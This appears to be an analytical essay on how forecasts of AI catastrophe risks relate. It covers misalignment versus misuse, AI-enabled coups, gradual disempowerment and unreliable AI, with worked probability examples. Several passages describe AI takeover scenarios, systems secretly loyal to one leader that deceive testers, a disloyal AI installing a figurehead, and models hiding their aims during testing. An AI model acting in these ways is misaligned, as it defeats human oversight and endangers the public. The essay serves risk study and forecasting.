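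These sceptics expect AI to outperform people at most mental work, yet they give a low estimate of catastrophe. Their low estimate must mostly have other causes, such as a belief that society would respond well, that killing everyone is very hard, or that AI will gain power much more slowly than skill. Some of them argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, and that a long tail of tasks would still require people.

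They may still disagree with the other camp about higher levels of capability. The median sceptic said AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant said 2045. The answer depends on both what AI can do and how much control people give it, so the 405-year gap is not purely a disagreement about capability. Still, people who agree about "powerful AI" can expect very different things to happen afterwards.

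Narayanan and Kapoor consider a takeover by misaligned AI unlikely because they expect slow adoption and controllable systems, but they don't rate every AI risk low. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* takes many social harms seriously, including mass surveillance, growing inequality, job losses in particular occupations and the decline of the free press. They argue that these harms matter more than the catastrophic ones if AI is a normal technology, much as the Industrial Revolution brought misery to many workers even though its machines stayed under human control.

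Narayanan and Kapoor's case shows that people with low expectations of AI needn't rate every risk low. This fits the idea that structural harms depend less on capability than misalignment does. It also shows how much a survey's choice of harms affects whether someone's estimates look all high or all low. If a survey covered only the deaths of a tenth of humanity, Narayanan and Kapoor would probably give low estimates for everything, as Victor does, but their answers would be mixed if it also covered surveillance and inequality.

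## Which risks are negatively linked

Believing that AI systems will reliably do what people tell them is a reason to worry less about misalignment but more about criminals and dictators, who could then rely on those systems. The two risks are negatively linked. At a fixed level of capability, learning that one is higher should lower a person's estimate of the other. A forecaster who rates every risk high, or every risk low, may be overlooking links like this.

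Negative links can arise because one catastrophe prevents another, or because two risks depend in opposite ways on something besides capability.

### When one catastrophe prevents another

If a misaligned AI system wipes out humanity in 2050, no terrorist can do so in 2060. Causes of death compete in the same way, since someone who dies of a heart attack at 60 can't die of cancer at 70. Statisticians describe such competition with hazards, which here are the chances that each catastrophe happens in a given year if no other has happened first.

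Suppose the yearly hazard of AI misuse ending civilisation is 0.5% for the next 75 years. If that were the only danger, the chance of it happening within the period would be 1 − 0.995⁷⁵, or 31%. If misalignment adds a yearly hazard of 3%, the chance that one or the other ends civilisation within the period is 93%. Misalignment is six times as likely as misuse to do so in any year, so it accounts for six sevenths of that total and leaves 13% for misuse. The yearly hazard from misuse is still 0.5%, and the estimate for the whole period falls only because civilisation will probably have fewer years in which misuse could end it.

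If the hazards are a tenth as large, the chance of a misuse catastrophe is 3.7% when misuse is considered alone and 3.3% when misalignment is also a risk. This is a drop of about a tenth, compared with more than half in the first estimate. The fact that one catastrophe would rule out the other therefore lowers pessimists' estimates far more than optimists'.

Nora and Victor show the same contrast. Suppose each of their figures is the chance of one catastrophe considered alone, and any of the three catastrophes would prevent the other two. Nora's chance of each catastrophe actually happening then falls from 20% to about 16% for misuse, from 15% to about 12% for misalignment, and from 25% to about 21% for structural risk. Victor's chance for misuse falls only from 1% to 0.99%.

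The probabilities of outcomes that exclude one another also can't add up to more than 100%. Someone who is 90% sure that a misaligned system will permanently take over the world by 2100 can give at most 10% to all the catastrophes that would prevent this, combined. A sceptic who gives each catastrophe 1% stays far below the 100% limit.

Exclusion matters only for catastrophes that come close to ending civilisation. An engineered virus that killed a million people would leave billions alive to suffer a second disaster. It might make the second more likely by weakening governments, or less likely by frightening them into strict rules for AI. Exclusion also shouldn't lower the answer if a survey asks for the chance of a misuse catastrophe assuming that nothing else ends civilisation first. Two pessimists with identical beliefs could give 31% and 13% because they read the same question differently.

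### How a second belief can hide a negative link

Obedience is how reliably an AI system does what the person directing it wants. Let *C* be how capable a person expects AI to be and *A* how obedient they expect it to be. Measure both in standard deviations from the average belief, so that each has a variance of 1, and assume that the two beliefs are unrelated. Suppose that people score the risks as follows:

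misalignment = *C* − 0.7*A*

misuse = *C* + 0.7*A*

The scores aren't probabilities. A score of zero means average worry, and the 0.7 is invented. Four people are enough to show what happens:

| What the person expects | *C* | *A* | Misalignment | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable, obedient AI | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| Capable, disobedient AI | 1 | −1 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| Weak, obedient AI | −1 | 1 | −1.7 | −0.3 |
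| Weak, disobedient AI | −1 | −1 | −0.3 | −1.7 |

Everyone in the table has a bundle, because the first two people rate both risks above average and the last two rate both below. The covariance, which here is the average product of each person's two scores, is +0.51, and the correlation is about 0.34.

But of the two people who expect capable AI, the one who worries more about misalignment worries less about misuse. The same is true of the two who expect weak AI. Across all four people, the covariance between the two worries is the variance of *C* minus 0.49 times the variance of *A*, or 1 − 0.49 = 0.51. Within either pair, *C* doesn't vary, so the covariance is −0.49.

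A researcher who saw only the positive correlation could miss the negative link between the two risks. Controlling for beliefs about capability would reveal that link only if the survey measured those beliefs well. If the survey's measure of capability belief had a reliability of 0.42, as in the earlier example, the covariance left after controlling for it would be 1 − 0.42 − 0.49, or +0.09. The remaining covariance would be negative only if the reliability were above 0.51.

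The arithmetic also applies to one person's uncertainty. Suppose Nora learns from a reliable source that misalignment is more dangerous than she thought, but not why. With these numbers, she should also raise her estimate for misuse, because greater capability is the more likely explanation. If the source adds that capability will match her expectations and that training methods are failing to make systems obedient, she should lower her estimate for misuse.

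### Misalignment and misuse of an obedient system

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, describe the conflict as a dilemma. They consider AI that is much better than people at every kind of intellectual work and powerful enough to dominate humanity. If its goals differ from those its designers intended, it has a reason to seize power, because power helps with almost any goal. If it pursues the goals of the people directing it, those people can use it to seize power. They couldn't do so with a disobedient system, because a long plan to subjugate a country would fail if the system kept pursuing other goals.

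Some current training methods could make misuse easier in this way. Developers use people's ratings of a model's answers to train it to be helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty make a model more useful to a poisoner as well as a pharmacist. Harmlessness training is meant to keep the model from helping the poisoner, but a small amount of further training can undo it. Another method, representation engineering, changes a model's internal activity directly. It can make the model more honest or less inclined to seek power, but someone with access to the model's internals can also use it to do the opposite.

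The best objection to the dilemma is that a model that obeys its developer may refuse a criminal. OpenAI's tests, in which GPT-6 Astra let through a much smaller share of forbidden hacking requests than its predecessor did, are an example. A model that follows its developer's rules more reliably is better aligned with the developer and harder for customers to misuse. So the effect of obedience depends on whom the system obeys:

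| Whom or what the system obeys | Misalignment | Misuse by customers | Misuse by the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever gives the instructions | Lower | Higher | Higher |
| The developer, even against the customer | Lower | Lower | Higher |
| Fixed ethical rules, even against the developer | Lower if the rules are good | Lower | Lower |

Each row compares a system with an equally capable one that obeys nobody reliably. The last row looks best, but if the rules turn out to be bad, nobody can correct the system. Many safety researchers therefore want AI to be corrigible, meaning that people can change its goals later. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that this would also let an unscrupulous person give it terrible goals.

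They accept that, in principle, obedience needn't lead to misuse. If a system served the interests of everyone it could affect, there would be no potential victims. They doubt this would protect people in practice, because so many others could redirect the system. Customers can trick it, developers can retrain it, a government can coerce the developers, and anyone who steals the model gains the same control as the developers. Companies also have a commercial reason to build systems that do what customers want.

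The effect on misuse becomes smaller as obedience improves. Suppose a criminal's plan needs an AI system to follow instructions at 20 steps in a row. If the system follows them 90% of the time at each step, the plan works 12% of the time. At 99%, it works 82% of the time, and at 99.9%, it works 98% of the time. The last improvement makes disobedience ten times rarer but raises the criminal's chance of success by only about a fifth. A developer that stopped at 99% would have made most of the misuse possible while leaving more misalignment than necessary.

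Many other factors raise or lower the risks of misuse and misalignment together. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that slowing the race between developers, or requiring outsiders to assess systems before release, would probably reduce both risks.

Misalignment risk is negatively linked to the risk of misuse by people the system obeys, including its developers, a government that controls them, and anyone who can download an open model and retrain it. The link doesn't apply to misuse by customers of a well-guarded model, because obedience to the developer reduces both this misuse and misalignment. A forecaster who worries mostly about dictators should therefore adjust more for the link than one who worries mostly about customers with criminal plans.

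### AI takeover and coups by people using AI

A person who wanted to seize a country would need AI systems that obeyed them and not the country's laws. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, describes three dangers: AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader, systems that are secretly loyal to someone, and exclusive access to the most powerful systems. According to the report's online summary, even dictators now depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. A leader with robot soldiers and AI officials wouldn't need their cooperation. Past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening, so controlling part of an automated army might be enough.

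Such a coup and an AI takeover exclude each other in one sense, because the human leader and the AI can't both have the final say over the same country. The coup also succeeds only if the AI lets the leader rule, whereas in a takeover the AI keeps power for its own ends.

Suppose Nora thinks there is a 20% chance that AI systems will seize a major country, whether for a person or for themselves, and a 50% chance that they would be loyal to a human leader if that happened. Her estimates are 10% for a human-led coup and 10% for an AI takeover. If she becomes 80% confident of their loyalty, the estimates become 16% and 4%. If she instead keeps loyalty at 50% and doubles the chance of a seizure to 40%, both rise to 20%.

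The chance of any seizure depends on how much of the army uses AI, how far one developer leads the others, and how well outsiders can inspect its systems. Davidson and colleagues see close parallels between the two threats and recommend many of the same protections against both, such as testing AI systems for hidden loyalties, monitoring what they do, and preventing insiders from tampering with training.

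Secret loyalties also make misalignment and misuse harder to tell apart. In one of the report's scenarios, the head of an AI project orders its systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation passes the loyalty on until the armed forces are using systems that will obey him in a coup. Such a system is misaligned from the point of view of the generals who deploy it, since it deceives their testers and pursues a hidden aim, but it is obeying the man who ordered the loyalty. Anyone who thinks this scenario is likely should raise their estimates for both misalignment and misuse.

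Commenters on the online summary disagree about whether a coup would make a later AI takeover less likely. Some argue that a successful coup would end the race between developers in that country. It would also be evidence that the AI is obedient, because it could have kept power but handed it to the leader. Others reply that rival countries might keep racing, and that a misaligned system might install a human leader as a figurehead for as long as that was useful. An attempted coup would also give a misaligned system a good opportunity to take over, because a plotter whom most people oppose can't easily use people to keep the AI under control.

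A disloyal AI might install the leader as a figurehead, which makes the leader's taking office much weaker evidence that the AI is loyal. Suppose that before the coup an observer thinks the AI is equally likely to be loyal or disloyal, that a loyal AI would certainly install the leader, and that a disloyal one would do so 40% of the time as a trick. After the leader takes office, the probability that the AI is loyal rises from 50% to only 71%.

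A belief about AI obedience is not enough to justify a high estimate for coups. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* points out that concentrated power does not by itself amount to catastrophe or permanent disempowerment. Someone who predicts either must also explain why courts, elections and other ways of correcting a government would fail.

A forecaster's belief about whether AI would be obedient should strongly affect who they think would end up in charge after a seizure of power. It is a weaker guide to whether people with higher overall estimates for coups should have higher or lower estimates for AI takeover, because the two risks share many preconditions. Most people who rate one high should probably rate the other fairly high too, unless they have a firm view about whether the AI would be loyal.

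### Sudden takeover and gradual loss of influence

People could also lose control without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies and governments that compete by replacing workers with AI could leave people with so little bargaining power that human wishes hardly matter, even if each system did the task it was given. This risk may be negatively linked to a sudden takeover by one system, because the two depend on different speeds of progress. A system that leaps ahead within months could seize power before gradual change got far, while slow progress shared among many developers would give no system such a lead. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, thezvi compares the gradual scenario to "slow takeoff", a relatively gradual rise to very powerful AI. The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies that the gradual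 risk is mostly not a separate one. It argues that if AI is well aligned, the people who own companies or run governments would stay in charge, so the result would be concentrated power. If AI is badly misaligned, the danger would again be a takeover, and anything in between might not last, because millions of AI systems would be working on alignment. In the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one co-author adds that gradual disempowerment makes a takeover more likely, much as races between developers do. The negative link is therefore weak, because although fast progress favours a sudden takeover over gradual disempowerment, giving AI more and more control over companies and armies raises both risks.

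### Unreliable AI and highly competent AI

In the pairs so far, greater capability could raise both risks, while some other factor linked them negatively. Here, greater capability itself lowers the risk from unreliable AI and raises the risk from highly competent AI. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes between harms caused by incompetence, such as a face-recognition system that leads police to the wrong person, and harms caused by misdirected competence, such as an AI takeover.

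Reducing one kind of harm can increase the other. A developer might train a model to make fewer false statements, which would help a patient who asks it about a medicine. But the training might also help the model recognise when people are testing it, so a misaligned model could hide its aims or abilities more effectively. Jha and colleagues leave the frequency of this side effect to future experiments.

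Ruth's three earlier estimates were all several times Walter's because she expected more capable AI. Now suppose they agree that the chance of a catastrophe from unreliable AI is 8% at low capability, 4% at middle and 1% at high. Walter's estimate for this risk is then 6.7% and Ruth's is 2.6%, so here he is more pessimistic than she is.

Researchers can check whether people who rate AI takeover high also rate harm from unreliable AI high, for the same tasks and the same year. If they do, a belief in greater capability can't be the reason unless it raises both ratings. General distrust of AI companies or a fearful temperament would be a better explanation.

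However, the two harms needn't occur at the same time. Someone can expect unreliable systems to do great damage before 2030 and competent ones to do even more in 2045. The harms also needn't involve the same tasks, since a system could be superb at hacking and poor at reading medical scans. Even a single model can improve in one respect while getting worse in another. Jha and colleagues note that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini made false statements at higher rates than GPT-4.5, and warn that training a model to do better in mathematics may have this side effect.

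People's trust in AI complicates the link further. An error does most harm when nobody catches it, and people check AI less as it improves. Suppose a hospital asks AI systems of increasing quality to make 1,000 decisions each:

| Quality of the system | Share of decisions that are wrong | Share that nobody checks | Wrong decisions that nobody catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 10% | 5% | 5 |
| Good | 1% | 80% | 8 |
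| Excellent | 0.1% | 100% | 1 |

The good system makes a tenth as many errors as the poor one, but more of its errors reach patients, assuming that checking always catches an error. Harm from overtrusted AI can therefore rise with capability at first and fall later. While it is rising, someone who expects AI to improve should raise their estimates for both kinds of harm.

So greater capability raises one risk and lowers the other only within the same tasks and period, and only once errors are falling faster than people's vigilance. Under those conditions, the negative link is unusually easy to see because it should appear in the overall correlation. In the other pairs, a researcher has to hold capability fixed to find a negative link, whereas doing so here should make it disappear.

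### Present harms and extinction

Critics sometimes call the fear of extinction a distraction from the harms AI causes now. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) report this charge from advocates of "responsible development", who consider job losses and misinformation more urgent. Jha and colleagues find a similar argument among researchers who contrast concrete harms with speculative ones.

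The charge is about attention and money, which are limited. If a government has ten inspectors, those who test whether a model can copy itself to another computer aren't testing whether it discriminates against job applicants. But evidence that an algorithm discriminates against job applicants isn't evidence that extinction is unlikely, so a person can consistently think both dangers are serious. Even the competition for attention may be weak, since Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with news headlines found no reliable drop in concern about present harms.

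Present harms might make extinction more likely. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises a scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and rights violations gradually weaken society. These harms then combine to set off a chain of events that ends in irreversible collapse. Anyone who accepts this scenario should worry more about a final catastrophe as present harms get worse.

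Jedlička objects that the scenario includes only feedback that increases the danger. People notice what a technology is doing to them, and they organise and resist. If growing harm led to a movement that slowed AI down, more harm now could mean less risk later. This negative link would come from public backlash rather than from competition for attention. Its strength is hard to predict, because Jedlička also expects resistance to AI to bring serious social conflict.

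Some precautions help with both kinds of danger. Jha and colleagues mention filtering a model's training data and having outsiders evaluate the model, though they warn that evaluators looking for one problem may miss the other. Without a specific argument about backlash, a high estimate for present harms is no reason to lower an estimate for extinction.

### What pessimists and optimists should concede

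Which risks a pessimist should rate lower depends on why they are pessimistic. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist whose podcast interview Koçak and colleagues analyse, compares keeping a superintelligent system under control for ever to building a perpetual motion machine. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) calls a similar view the "extinction doctrine", whose central claim is that humanity will lose control of superintelligence once someone builds it. If nobody can control such a system, a dictator can't either, so a pessimist who holds this view should rate the risk of a dictator controlling superintelligence lower.

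Suppose a pessimist gives an 80% chance that superintelligence will exist by 2100 and a 90% chance that, if it does, people will permanently lose control of it. That implies a 72% chance of losing control and leaves 8% for futures in which superintelligence exists and people keep control of it. The pessimist can't also give a 30% chance to a permanent dictatorship whose ruler controls superintelligence, because that outcome has to fit within the 8%, along with every good outcome in which people stay in control.

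This pessimist can still expect terrorists to use weaker systems first, or a would-be dictator to attempt a coup and lose control to the AI. They should also concede that the kinds of errors AI makes today will matter less in any task that superintelligence does well. If they expect several different catastrophes, each so final that only one can happen, they should check that the probabilities add up to no more than 100%.

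People may think misalignment is unlikely for different reasons, and their reason affects which other risks they should take seriously. If they expect AI to do whatever people tell it, they should worry more about the people giving the orders than someone who expects equally capable but disobedient systems does. If they expect AI to remain weak, they needn't worry much about dictators using it, but they should expect unreliable systems to keep doing harm wherever people trust them too much.

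A third reason for optimism is that no single company or government will control the best systems for long. In an interview that Koçak and colleagues compare with Yampolskiy's, the AI researcher Yann LeCun argues that breakthroughs spread quickly through the industry, so nobody gains a lasting and decisive advantage. If he is right, coups and a takeover by a single system should be less likely, but more criminals will also get capable systems. LeCun replies that people will have AI assistants at least as capable as the attackers' systems, and that these will block manipulative messages as a spam filter blocks junk mail. A low estimate for misuse therefore depends on a separate belief that defenders will keep up, which is harder to support for engineered viruses than for manipulative messages.

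An optimist can make any of these concessions and still have low estimates. Suppose Victor keeps his view of capability but decides AI will be more obedient than he had assumed. He might lower his estimate for misalignment from 0.5% to 0.3% and raise his estimate for misuse from 1% to 1.5%. His misuse estimate would then be five times his misalignment estimate instead of twice, but both would still be far below Nora's.
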